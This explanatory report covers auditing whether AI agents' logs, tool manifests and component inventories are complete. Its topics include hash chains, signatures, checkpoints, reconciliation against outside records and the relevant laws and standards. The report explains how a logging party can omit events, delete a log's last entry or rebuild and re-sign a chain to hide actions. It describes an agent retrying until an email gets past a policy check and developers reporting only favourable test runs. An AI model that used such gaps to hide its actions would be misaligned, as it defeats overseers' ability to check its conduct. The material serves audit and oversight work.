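# Checking whether an AI developer's logs, tool lists and component inventories are complete

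## What does it mean for an AI system's records to be complete?

In an audit of an AI system, someone who did not build or run the system examines whether it and its operator did what the operator claims. The auditor usually was not present for the events, so they work from records of what the system did, which tools it could use, and which models, data and software make it up. The developer or its software usually wrote these records. Missing entries are harder to detect than false ones, because the auditor has no entry to check and the file may still look complete.

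The difficulty is greatest with agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools, such as programs that read a file, query a database or send an email. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, passes messages between the model and the tools, executes the tool calls and usually writes the log of the run's events. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness, and found none. Thirteen kept no such record, and the other three kept an append-only log that the harness also wrote. A language model did the reading for this audit and had to quote the file and line for each verdict. A second model, from another vendor, also found no such record in any framework.

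### Who records what during a run

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives a teaching case small enough to follow step by step. A firm runs an agent that is allowed to read one folder of documents, summarise it and email documents outside the firm. Firm policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment before it is sent, and an authorization server (a separate system that issues permissions) logs the approval.

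The loop works much as *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes it for agents in general. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions, stored memory and descriptions of the available tools, and sends the resulting prompt to the model. The model's reply contains a structured request to call a tool, here the email tool with a recipient and an attachment as arguments. The harness runs the tool, appends the result to the list of messages and sends the list back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that the task is done or the harness reaches its limit on steps.

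| Step | What the harness can log | Who else may hold a record |
|---|---|---|
| The user sends a request | The request and the prompt built from it | The chat service, if another party runs it |
| The model replies with a tool call | The prompt and the reply | The model provider |
| A person approves the email (10:02:11) | A reference to the approval | The authorization server |
| The harness runs the email tool (10:02:14) | Tool name, arguments, time | Often nobody |
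| The email leaves the firm (10:02:15) | The result that the tool returns | The firm's mail gateway; the recipient |
| The agent reports back | The final message | The user |

For this email, the harness's log and the records of the authorization server and the mail gateway show the same recipient and the same attachment fingerprint, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does. Because three separate systems wrote these records, they are much stronger evidence than a record from only one.

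A record is independent if the audited party does not control whoever writes it, so whether the records in the right-hand column are independent depends on who is being audited. Zhao and colleagues treat the agent and the team that runs it as the audited party, so a gateway run by the IT department counts as independent. If the auditor is examining the whole firm, the audited party controls the gateway too, and the remaining independent records are the recipient's mailbox and the model provider's copy of the exchange. Such copies can be good evidence. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from one set of 84 runs, and each matched their own test environment's log byte for byte.

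Where a tool runs also affects who can record its execution. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* separates client tools, which run in the customer's application, from server tools such as web search, which run on Anthropic's infrastructure. The customer's software can record a client tool's execution, but it can log only what a server tool returns, so a record of the server tool's execution has to come from Anthropic. What users see is weak evidence of either. Pirch and colleagues point out that the full message list holds every tool call and result, but how much of it reaches the user depends on the channel and the verbosity setting.

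### Logs, tool manifests and component inventories

Besides logs, an auditor may have to test tool manifests and component inventories for gaps. A tool manifest is the declared list of tools that an agent may call, with their parameters. A component inventory is the list of models, datasets, software, services and hardware that make up the system. An inventory in a standard machine-readable format is called an AI bill of materials, or AIBOM.

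A manifest is evidence of what an agent could do, but finding out what it did requires a log or some other trace of the run. Zhao and colleagues construct a case in which the manifest lets the agent email any address, although its task involves a single outside lawyer. That permission is worth knowing about, but it doesn't show which emails the agent sent. Manifests also go out of date. Pirch and colleagues studied open-source assistants of the OpenClaw type, which run on people's own machines and can modify their own code or install third-party "skills" (packages of instructions, sometimes with tools of their own). A manifest that was accurate when written can therefore be missing several tools a few days later, even if nobody lied.

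Accountants make the same distinction between events and things. They test transactions over a period, such as sales, and balances at a date, such as the machinery a company owns. A log resembles a record of transactions, and an inventory resembles a record of balances.

### Completeness, occurrence and integrity

Much of the vocabulary comes from financial auditing. International Standard on Auditing 315 (revised 2019) sets out the assertions that auditors test in a company's accounts, and ACCA, a professional body for accountants, explains them in a guide for exam candidates. Occurrence means that the sales in the ledger happened and belong to the company. Completeness means that the ledger leaves out no sale that belongs in it. Accountants use "occurrence" for events and "existence" for balances, but one word is enough for both with AI inventories. For an agent's log, occurrence means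 that every entry corresponds to something that happened, and completeness means that everything that happened within the stated scope has an entry.

People often mistake integrity for completeness, but they are separate properties. A record has integrity if nobody has changed it since it was written. Engineers protect integrity with a seal, which can be a signature, a checksum or a hash chain. In a hash chain, each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before, so a later edit breaks the chain. Dai and colleagues tested whether a hash chain would reveal that a harness had written a false log. They added one to the log of aider, a coding agent, then made aider leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and add a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The chain verified in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the log after the harness wrote it. Zhao and colleagues formally prove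 that no seal on a party's own entries can establish that none are missing.

Dai and colleagues sort false records into omissions, fabrications and rewrites. An omission breaks completeness and a fabrication breaks occurrence. A rewrite, such as logging a failed test as passed, breaks both because it puts a false entry in place of the true one. Integrity also fails if someone alters the record after it is written. An engineer who deletes an entry the next morning breaks integrity, and a good seal will expose the deletion, but integrity is intact if the harness never wrote the entry.

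### Which way a test runs

An auditor tests occurrence and completeness by working in opposite directions. In ACCA's example, the auditor tests the occurrence of sales by picking entries from the ledger and tracing them back to invoices, dispatch notes and customer orders. To test completeness, the auditor starts from the customer orders and traces them forward into the ledger. Similarly, an auditor can check that machines listed in a register exist by finding a selection of them on the factory floor, and can check whether the register is missing any by picking machines on the floor and looking for them in the register.

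The PCAOB, which regulates company auditors in the United States, says in its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, that an auditor cannot detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones and has to select from a source that includes the omissions. An auditor might sample shipping documents to find unrecorded sales, or the company's later payments to find unrecorded debts.

Suppose an auditor draws 200 emails from an agent's log and finds every one of them in the mail gateway's delivery list. This is decent evidence of occurrence but no evidence of completeness, and drawing 2,000 emails wouldn't change that. To test completeness, the auditor has to start with the gateway's list and look for each delivery in the log. In one variant of the teaching case, this check immediately turns up a discrepancy. The log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes verification, but it lists three external emails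 with attachments while the gateway lists four.

Even then the auditor knows only that the two records disagree. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a path that the harness does not log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Reconciliation means matching the two records item by item in both directions and then explaining whatever fails to match, which can be the larger part of the work. The outside source also covers only some kinds of action, so a mail gateway can reveal an unlogged email but not an unlogged file deletion.

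### Complete with respect to what?

No log contains everything, so the claim "our logs are complete" is meaningful only if it specifies which systems, period, types of event and fields it covers. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging but, as Zhao and colleagues observe, does not specify which records would settle a given claim. They propose that whoever makes a claim about an agent should fix four things before anyone reads a record: the policy and its version, the actions and period, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

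Once its scope is specified, the firm's slogan, "a person approves every external email", becomes a claim about emails with an attachment that the agent sent to external addresses between 1 and 31 March 2026, under version 3 of a named policy. An auditor can check this claim, but it is narrower than the slogan because it excludes emails without attachments. A record can be complete for a scope that leaves out important cases, so it helps for an auditor to question the scope before counting anything.

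The fields in each record are the easiest part of the scope to overlook. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a shared format for software that traces model calls, lists token counts (the amount of text that went in and came out) as recommended and the messages as opt-in. A developer who follows the recommendations but adds no opt-in fields could log every model call without recording what any of them contained.

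### Putting numbers on it

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, offer measures for this. They derive five conditions from what a defensible verdict on an agent's action needs. The auditor must be able to recover the action, see the phase of the run in which it took place, decide from the record whether it complied with policy, trace who was responsible, and trust that nobody has altered the evidence. They grade the last, integrity, from no protection through append-only and hash-chained to signed. Action recovery and phase coverage bear most directly on completeness, and each has two measures.

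For actions, the measures are:

- Action coverage rate = relevant actions with at least one recorded field ÷ all relevant actions.
- Record fidelity = the average, over the actions that do appear in the record, of required fields recorded ÷ fields required.

The required fields are the smallest set from which someone could reconstruct the action's outward effect.

In an invented example, an agent takes ten relevant actions. It makes six look-ups in files and databases, then tries twice to send an email, and a policy check blocks it both times. It then asks a person for approval and sends a changed version. The harness logs only actions that succeed, so eight of the ten appear, and the action coverage rate is 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8. Each action has four required fields: tool, arguments, result and caller. Five of the eight entries have all four, so the record fidelity depends on how many the other three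 have. It is 5 ÷ 8 = 0.625 if they have none, and (5 × 1 + 3 × 0.5) ÷ 8 = 0.8125 if they have two each.

Record fidelity excludes the two missing actions, so it and coverage should be reported together. Their product, 0.65, is the share of all the required information about the run that the log contains. A developer can raise coverage to 8 ÷ 8 = 1.0 without adding an entry by narrowing the scope to successful actions. Under Nian and colleagues' convention, a run with no relevant actions also scores 1.

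An average score can also hide a gap that makes a check impossible. A log in which every entry has three of its four required fields scores 0.75 on fidelity. If the missing field is the approver's name, and no other record supplies it, nobody can use the log to check any of the approvals. More generally, Nian and colleagues prove that when every relevant entry lacks a field that a policy depends on, compliance with that policy is undecidable, however many events the log contains.

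The measures for phases work on stretches of consecutive steps of the same kind. Lifecycle phase coverage is the share of these stretches that an auditor can identify from the record. Gap burden is the total length of the missing stretches, in steps or in time. It is needed because a coverage of 0.9 may mean one missing step or a thousand. The invented run has three stretches (looking things up, blocked attempts, approved sending), and the log lacks the middle one, so coverage is 2 ÷ 3 and the gap burden is two steps. Without those two steps, the log shows that the agent sent an email but not that it kept trying until it got one past the check.

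The action coverage rate and both phase measures need a count of what happened, and that count cannot come from the log under test. An auditor has to establish it independently, whereas the author of an invented run can simply set it at ten. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, which is that phase coverage does not distinguish a phase that never took place from one that nobody recorded. They suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase but otherwise leave the problem open. They have not yet computed the full set of measures on a deployed system or said what score would be good enough.

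### How gaps arise

Many gaps exist because nobody wrote code to record the event. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If a model's reply contains several calls, or one with an invalid argument, the harness rejects the reply and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent unmodified and found such gaps in 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model. They do not suggest that anyone intended the gaps. Such a gap should recur whenever the same situation does, so an auditor can look for it by reading the code or repeating the run.

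Other entries existed but were lost because a disk filled up or a process crashed before saving them. In the teaching case, a storage migration destroys an hour of the authorization server's log, and one email from that hour has no approval on file. Reporting a violation would be a mistake, since the approval may have been recorded in the lost hour. Zhao and colleagues call the email undecidable and report the lost log as a separate failure. Losses like this tend to remove every entry in an interval, whatever its content.

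Firms also lawfully delete logs on a schedule, partly to save money and partly because privacy law discourages keeping personal data longer than necessary. An auditor who asks in September for logs from March may find that a 90-day retention rule has deleted them. If a retention rule caused a gap, the gap should end at the cut-off date, and the firm should have a written policy that predates the audit. Scattered gaps after the cut-off need another explanation.

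The last cause is deliberate omission, of the kind Dai and colleagues induced in aider. It is likely to be selective, removing the awkward entry and leaving the ones around it, but it isn't always. Someone who wants to keep an exchange from an auditor can also switch off the recording of message content or shorten the retention period, and the result will look like an ordinary configuration choice. An auditor who finds such a setting can usefully ask when it was changed and who changed it.

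## What do laws, standards and audit schemes require?

A missing entry is a breach only if someone had a duty to record it. By October 2026, legislators and standards bodies had mostly required developers to produce records and keep them for a time, and a few laws and voluntary schemes had added an outside auditor. A duty to look for missing entries is much rarer. The logging articles of the EU AI Act, the audit section of a new Illinois law and the G7's guidance on AI inventories do not include one.

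### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility for logs between the provider, which develops a system and markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider to keep these logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless another law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Deleting logs after 90 days would normally not comply.

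Both duties apply only to logs under the company's control. If a recruitment agent calls a search tool that runs on a third company's servers, the record of the tool's execution may be outside the control of both the provider and the deployer. In that case, neither article requires anyone to keep it.

The duties also apply only to high-risk systems, which are those used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and those that fall under the product-safety laws listed in Annex I. A coding agent isn't high-risk merely because it acts on its own, so these articles don't cover many of the agents an auditor might want to examine.

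Nobody has to comply with Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the Act's high-risk duties, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. These dates apply to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, and those sections contain all three articles.

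Article 12 is fairly vague about which events belong in the log. It requires events relevant to three tasks: spotting situations where the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, the provider's monitoring after sale, and the deployer's monitoring of daily operation. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. For these systems, the log must show when each use began and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input data led to a match, and who verified the result. An auditor can therefore check a face-recognition system's log for specific fields, but must first argue from the three tasks what a recruitment system's log should contain.

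Suppose a recruitment system ranks 300 applicants but its log contains only 290 rankings. An auditor who knew both numbers could reasonably ask about the other ten, but the logging articles do not require anyone to count the applicants and compare the two numbers. Under Article 21, a competent authority can demand the logs with a reasoned request, but it would receive the same 290 entries.

### Two draft standards on logging

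Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail. According to Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical foundation for logging, and the European standard prEN 18229-1 adapts it to the AI Act. If the EU cites the European standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it will be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

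Neither standard had been published as of September 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage by June and was still there in early September, according to its catalogue entry, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, went out on 28 May 2026 for enquiry, the round of comments from national standards bodies. Its listing gives a publication date of 30 May 2027. An older listing, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), gives 14 June 2027 for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970. If those dates hold, providers of Annex III systems will have about six months to apply the finished texts before the logging duties begin.

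The European draft lets the provider decide how much traceability suits the system's purpose, partly by looking at the hazardous situations it has identified. If one of those situations could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which could be far longer than six months. CEN defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the system's logs a "sufficient account" of how it was functioning. The account must let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

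This test judges whether the log is sufficient by using the log itself as evidence. If someone used the system for a forbidden purpose while logging was off, an account reconstructed from the remaining entries could still look normal. The draft has clauses on choosing which events to log, reassessing that choice, storage, retention and log protection, but no clause heading refers to checking the log against another record.

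The draft's definition of integrity could also mislead an auditor. It comes from an information-security standard, ISO/IEC 27000, where the word means "accuracy and completeness" and not only freedom from later changes. A vendor might show that its log is signed, claim "integrity" on that basis, and leave a reader of the draft believing that the log is also complete. An auditor should ask which meaning the vendor intends.

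The draft's definition of an event may help with completeness because it includes an expected change that does not occur, such as a nightly safety check that failed to run. If providers log such non-events, an auditor will sometimes be able to distinguish an activity that never took place from one that nobody recorded. Nian and colleagues did not resolve this difficulty in their measure of phase coverage.

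### Guidance on component inventories

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum elements for an AIBOM in May. The seven groups of elements cover the inventory document itself, the system as a whole, its models, its datasets, its infrastructure, its security measures and its performance indicators. For example, the inventory should list each model's name, version and producer, and a hash, or fingerprint, of its files.

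The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's guidance deals with unknown details better than with unknown components. If a model's producer supplies no version number, whoever compiles the inventory should record the version as unknown. They should do the same for the hash if they have no access to the model's files. Readers can then see these gaps and ask about them. But if the compiler overlooks a whole component, the inventory has no row in which to write "unknown", and the guidance provides no rule or test for that case.

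Two of the elements can still help an auditor find omissions. First, the inventory's author should state the stage of development at which it was generated. An inventory made from source code before the build may well lack components that the build adds, so the auditor knows where to look first. Second, the inventory should cover the outside services that the system calls and the tools it uses. This overlaps with what a tool manifest declares, so an auditor can compare the two lists, although the comparison is weaker if the same team wrote both.

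General software guidance, which also applies to AI software, goes further on coverage. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US cybersecurity agency issued with seventeen partner agencies in July 2026, calls for a list of every component of the software, including the components that other components depend on. The 2021 version called for only the top-level components. The list may omit files that are not code. Read literally, that could exempt a model's weights and training data, which the G7's elements cover.

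CISA wants a full inventory partly so that, when someone reports a new vulnerability in a component, recipients can conclude that they are unaffected if the component isn't listed. If the inventory omits a vulnerable component that they use, they will wrongly conclude that they are safe.

The agency also distinguishes between information the author does not have and information the author is withholding. An author who leaves a required field empty should state which applies, and recipients may treat an inventory as incomplete if the author withholds essential details. Auditors would do well to adopt this distinction, because the two cases call for different follow-up questions. However, it relies on the author's honesty and doesn't help with components that have no entry in the inventory.

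CISA's guidance does not cover methods for confirming an inventory's accuracy, coverage and completeness. A signature can assure the recipient only that the inventory arrived as its author created it. For checking the contents, CISA suggests starting with public repositories of open-source code and tools that analyse the finished program for components missing from the list. Neither set of guidance creates a legal duty, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires some developers, as manufacturers of products with digital elements, to include a software inventory in their technical documentation.

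### Outside audits

Illinois has the strongest audit duty. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. These are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that California and New York law have no equivalent. Only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the Act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeat violations.

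The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the section of the Act on safety frameworks, which are a company's published protocols for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. The developer must publish and follow its framework, which has to cover risks from internal use, including a model getting around oversight. If the developer promises in its framework that staff review all activity by internal agents, the auditor can hardly assess compliance without asking whether the activity log is complete. Without such a promise, the auditor has less reason to ask. The section sets retention periods for audit reports and redacted passages but none for logs.

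It does not name a completeness test either, although two provisions could support one. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and logging is plausibly one of them. The audit must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial auditing, where the PCAOB requires a search for omitted items to start from a source that would include them. It is unsettled whether the phrase makes that rule apply to AI audits, so an auditor who wants to rely on the rule would be safer writing the test into the engagement terms.

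The auditor's access is fairly broad and covers "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. But the developer may, for security or confidentiality, restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read materials on the developer's premises. These limits obstruct reconciliation, which requires comparing two lists side by side. If the auditor cannot take the developer's log away and the mail provider will not send its own list to the developer's office, the auditor cannot compare them. The audit report must describe the method and the kind of information reviewed, so readers should at least be able to see whether the auditor used any outside record.

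The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. A developer that claims to log everything its internal agents do could break this rule if the log has known gaps. It would have a defence if it made the claim in good faith and on reasonable grounds, but that defence is probably weaker for a developer that never looked for gaps than for one that looked and found none.

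California's AB 1405, on the registration of AI auditors, became law on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The April 2025 version of the bill would have enrolled auditors with a state agency and set minimum standards for AI audits under other state statutes (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 1405*, 2025). A register can help developers find auditors and help the state discipline bad ones, but the requirement to have an audit must come from elsewhere.

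The White House accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 has no legal force. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). A signatory company that refused to give its auditor a set of logs would risk embarrassment but no penalty under the accord.

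### How much an auditor gets to see

Voluntary schemes differ mainly in how deeply an outsider may look. A January 2026 proposal for auditing frontier developers defines four AI Assurance Levels, each providing more confidence in the findings than the one below. It recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, while the higher levels still need technical groundwork. The proposal calls for deep, secure access to non-public information, and it covers internal deployments and how a company makes safety decisions as well as public products. Including internal deployments helps auditors check completeness because customers have no record of an agent that only employees use. At any level, an auditor who can reach only the sources a developer selected may be unable to tell a withheld log from one that never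 existed.

Large AI developers favour more limited access in their own guidance. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, recommends giving assessors the relevant documents and test results, and sometimes controlled use of the model, but only "the minimum information necessary". This limit is meant to protect assets such as model weights and training data, which is reasonable. But an auditor looking for omissions cannot specify in advance which file will reveal them, so a developer that applies the rule strictly could withhold the independent record needed to find them.

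The Frontier Model Forum's report calls checks on a developer's existing safety work "confirmatory assessments" and describes three forms. In replication testing, the assessor reruns important tests to see whether the results hold. In a methodology review, the assessor examines whether the tests measure what they claim to. In a holistic review, the assessor follows the argument from the results to the conclusion that a model is safe. The Forum acknowledges that a methodology review cannot catch errors that appear only when the tests run. It also acknowledges that the documents behind a holistic review describe the intended design, which may differ from the system as it operates.

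Replication is the most useful of the three for finding gaps because it can expose those that recur from run to run. But if the developer ran a test ten times and reported only the four runs that went well, an assessor who repeats those four may confirm every number without learning of the other six.

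## Why can a log not prove its own completeness?

The developer that reported only four of its ten test runs could sign the log of those four, and the signature would verify. A seal protects only the entries in a log, so it can't reveal an event that was never logged. Seals are still useful, and many agents lack them. Pirch and colleagues report that most agents write a simple log file that a malicious skill or tool can overwrite. An auditor needs to know which changes a seal exposes before deciding how much to rely on a "tamper-proof" log.

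### A hash chain with four entries

Suppose an agent's log has four entries. The harness copies the previous entry's fingerprint into each new entry and computes the new entry's fingerprint from its text and that previous fingerprint. The fingerprints here are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Event | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads a contract | none | 3a7f |
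| 2 | It emails a summary to the firm's lawyer | 3a7f | c210 |
| 3 | It emails the contract to a journalist | c210 | 88be |
| 4 | It tells the user that the task is done | 88be | 51d4 |

To check the chain, an auditor recomputes each entry's fingerprint and compares it with the copy in the next entry. If someone changes the address in entry 3, that entry's fingerprint becomes, say, 0b96, while entry 4 still contains 88be. Deleting entry 3 or swapping it with entry 2 also causes a mismatch. Deleting entry 4 causes no mismatch, because no later entry contains its fingerprint.

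Two experiments with synthetic logs show that a bare hash chain can miss deleted entries. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000, and the chain exposed every deletion except that of the last entry. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, deleted one record at random in each of 2,000 trials, and the chain exposed 88.2% of the deletions. Neither rate would carry over to a real log, because the rate depends on which entries are deleted. Someone who wants to hide the most recent event will delete the last entry, which the chain never exposes.

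A bare chain also fails against anyone who can rewrite the whole file. After changing entry 3, they can put 0b96 into entry 4 and compute a new fingerprint for that entry, and the chain will verify. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' prototype, writing a chained entry took a median of 48 microseconds, so rebuilding a log of 10,000 entries would take about half a second.

### Signatures and changing keys

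A signature makes it harder for outsiders to rewrite the log. The harness signs the latest fingerprint, 51d4, with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can verify the signature. Because 51d4 depends on every earlier entry, one signature covers all four entries. An intruder without the private key can rebuild the chain but can't sign the new final fingerprint. But the developer has the key, so it can rebuild the chain and sign it again.

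Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, dealt with an intruder who takes over the logging machine along with its current key. Their scheme, which they had set out a year earlier in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, changes the key after every entry:

1. The logging machine shares a secret starting key with a trusted machine elsewhere.
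2. For each new entry, it uses the current key to compute a code that authenticates the chain so far.
3. It hashes the key to produce the next one and destroys the old one.
4. When it closes the log, it writes a closing entry and destroys the last key.

An intruder who arrives after entry 100 finds only the key for entry 101, and cannot run the hash function backwards to recover earlier keys. They can delete old entries but not forge replacements. The trusted machine can recompute every key, so it will detect the damage at the next contact.

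Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that nothing protects the entries written after the takeover. They also point out that cryptography can reveal a deletion, but preventing one requires something like a paper printout. Auditing a developer raises a further problem because the scheme relies on the logging machine to destroy its old keys. A developer that controlled the machine from the beginning could keep the starting key and rewrite the whole log before the trusted machine received it.

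### Checkpoints and Merkle trees

A rebuilt chain ends in a different fingerprint, so someone outside the developer's control can detect the change if they already have a copy of the original final fingerprint. Such a copy is called a checkpoint. If an outsider has held 51d4 since the harness wrote entry 4, they can tell if the developer later changes any of the four entries.

| Change to the log | Does the chain alone expose it? | Does an outside checkpoint taken after entry 4 expose it? |
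|---|---|---|
| Someone edits entry 2 and leaves the later fingerprints alone | Yes | Yes |
| Someone swaps entries 2 and 3 and leaves the fingerprints alone | Yes | Yes |
| Someone deletes entry 4 | No | Yes |
| Someone edits entry 2 and rebuilds the chain | No | Yes |
| The harness never writes an entry for a fifth event | No | No |

If the developer removes entry 3 and rebuilds the chain before sending the checkpoint, the outsider will store the fingerprint of the shorter log. More frequent checkpoints leave less time for such changes. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish a fingerprint on a public blockchain for each batch of 100 entries, at a projected cost of $2.30 per 100,000 entries. At one entry per second, that means a checkpoint every 100 seconds. Batches of ten would cut the gap to ten seconds and raise the cost to about $23.

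Checkpoints can also expose a fork, where the developer shows different versions of the log to different auditors. Each version passes verification on its own, and Bindschaedler and colleagues found in their tests that only the published fingerprints revealed the discrepancy. They concede that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain if the parties have already agreed on an auditor.

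To confirm a single entry against a checkpoint, an auditor may have to work through much of a hash chain. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) reduced this work with a Merkle tree, which combines fingerprints in pairs. If L1 to L4 are the fingerprints of each of the four entries on its own, and H is the hash function, then the tree's root, which serves as the checkpoint, is H(H(L1, L2), H(L3, L4)).

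To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the developer supplies the entry, L4 and H(L1, L2). The auditor computes L3 from the entry, combines it with L4 and then with H(L1, L2), and compares the result with the root. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach put the proof at 3 kilobytes, compared with about 800 megabytes for a hash chain. A similar proof shows that the developer has only added entries since an earlier checkpoint. If that checkpoint was made when the log had three entries, the developer supplies H(L1, L2), L3 and L4. The auditor can then compute both the old root, with the fourth place left blank, and the new root.

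The same structure can let a log server delete old entries under an agreed retention rule and then prove that it deleted nothing else, so an auditor need not rely on the firm's explanation for missing entries.

Crosby and Wallach's threat model suits an AI audit better than Schneier and Kelsey's because they treat the logger as untrusted from the start. But they trust the clients, the programs that send events to the logger, to submit each event correctly. In an ordinary agent, the harness is both the client and the logger. Their tree can prove that an entry is present and that the log has only grown, but it cannot prove that the harness submitted every event.

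### Two histories that leave the same log

Zhao and colleagues turn this limitation into a proof. It concerns claims for which someone has already fixed the policy, the scope, the records with their writers, and the decision rule. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these, so it fails before anyone opens a record. The records must also be obtainable, a condition that Zhao and colleagues adapt from the questions accountants ask before they accept an assurance engagement. For a claim that every action in scope meets a policy, there are three possible verdicts:

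- **Contradicted:** the required records establish that an authenticated action within the scope violated the policy.
- **Supported:** evidence of coverage shows that the records captured every action within the scope, and each action conforms.
- **Undecidable:** the records establish neither, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

Suppose the policy requires a grant, a permission a person approved in advance, for every email the agent sends. In one history, the agent sends emails A and B, both with grants, and the log lists both. In another, the agent also sends C without a grant, but the harness doesn't record it, so the log still lists only A and B.

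If two histories leave the same records, an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict on both. When a claim is true in the first history and false in the second, "supported" would be wrong for the second and "contradicted" would be wrong for the first, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". Zhao and colleagues call this the same-records lemma.

The coverage corollary applies the lemma to whole classes of evidence. If a violating action could always have taken place without changing the independent records the auditor reads, no sound rule can return "supported". An auditor who reads only the developer's own records is always in this position. Under the integrity corollary, seals make no difference. The signatures, the hash chain and even a checkpoint held by an outsider are identical in the two histories, because they all cover a log that lists A and B.

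The proof is a few lines long, and its conclusion follows almost directly from the premise that a party can omit things from its own log. It is still useful for answering a common sales claim. Zhao and colleagues note that a September 2026 draft from the IETF, which develops internet standards, requires an agent's audit records to be tamper-evident. A vendor could meet that requirement with a log that omits half of what its agent did.

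The same reasoning applies to the missing fields that Nian and colleagues describe. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) gives the example of a log that records each message sent but not what kind of data the message contained or whether it left the company, so a harmless message and a leak could produce identical entries.

### The fourth email

The firm in the teaching case claims that a person approved every external email with an attachment that its agent sent in March. The agent's log has a valid signature and lists three such emails, but the mail gateway lists four. The harness may never have logged the fourth email, or someone may have later removed the entry, rebuilt the chain and signed it again. The signature would be valid in either case. A checkpoint held outside the firm could have exposed a removal, but there is none.

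The fourth email may be a violation because the authorization server has no grant for it. Zhao and colleagues call it undecidable because other people can use the agent's account and the claim covers only emails that the agent sent. The auditor could learn more if the gateway had recorded which program sent each message. If the agent's program sent the email, the agent's log would be incomplete, and the email would contradict the claim provided the server's log is complete. If an employee's mail program sent it, the claim would not cover it and it would not belong in the agent's log.

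The firm's claim still fails because of an email to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log and the gateway both recorded it with the same attachment fingerprint. The agent's chat interface logged a confirmation under a user's account, but the policy requires the server to issue a grant naming the recipient and the attachment. The server's log is complete for the relevant period and contains no such grant.

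A single email from the agent without a matching grant would refute the claim. To support it, an auditor would need a matching grant for every relevant delivery in March and a reason to believe that no email left by another route. If the gateway listed 400 deliveries and the auditor found grants for all of them, the auditor would still have to rule out a 401st email sent through a webmail site.

Proving a violation can also depend on a complete record. If the violation is a missing grant, the auditor must know that the server's log would have contained the grant had it existed. A rule against emailing a particular competitor is easier to enforce in this respect, because one authenticated delivery to the competitor proves a violation even if other records are missing.

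Zhao and colleagues have not tested how often auditors who use the method reach the right verdict. A claim must meet their conditions to deserve support, but meeting them does not guarantee that it does.

### What the proof assumes

Zhao and colleagues assume that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. Dai and colleagues' tests on aider showed that real harnesses can do both. Without the assumption, a claim is no easier to support, because the log can be wrong in more ways, and it is harder to refute. The case against the press email relies partly on the agent's own log entry to show that the agent sent it, and that entry would no longer be proof.

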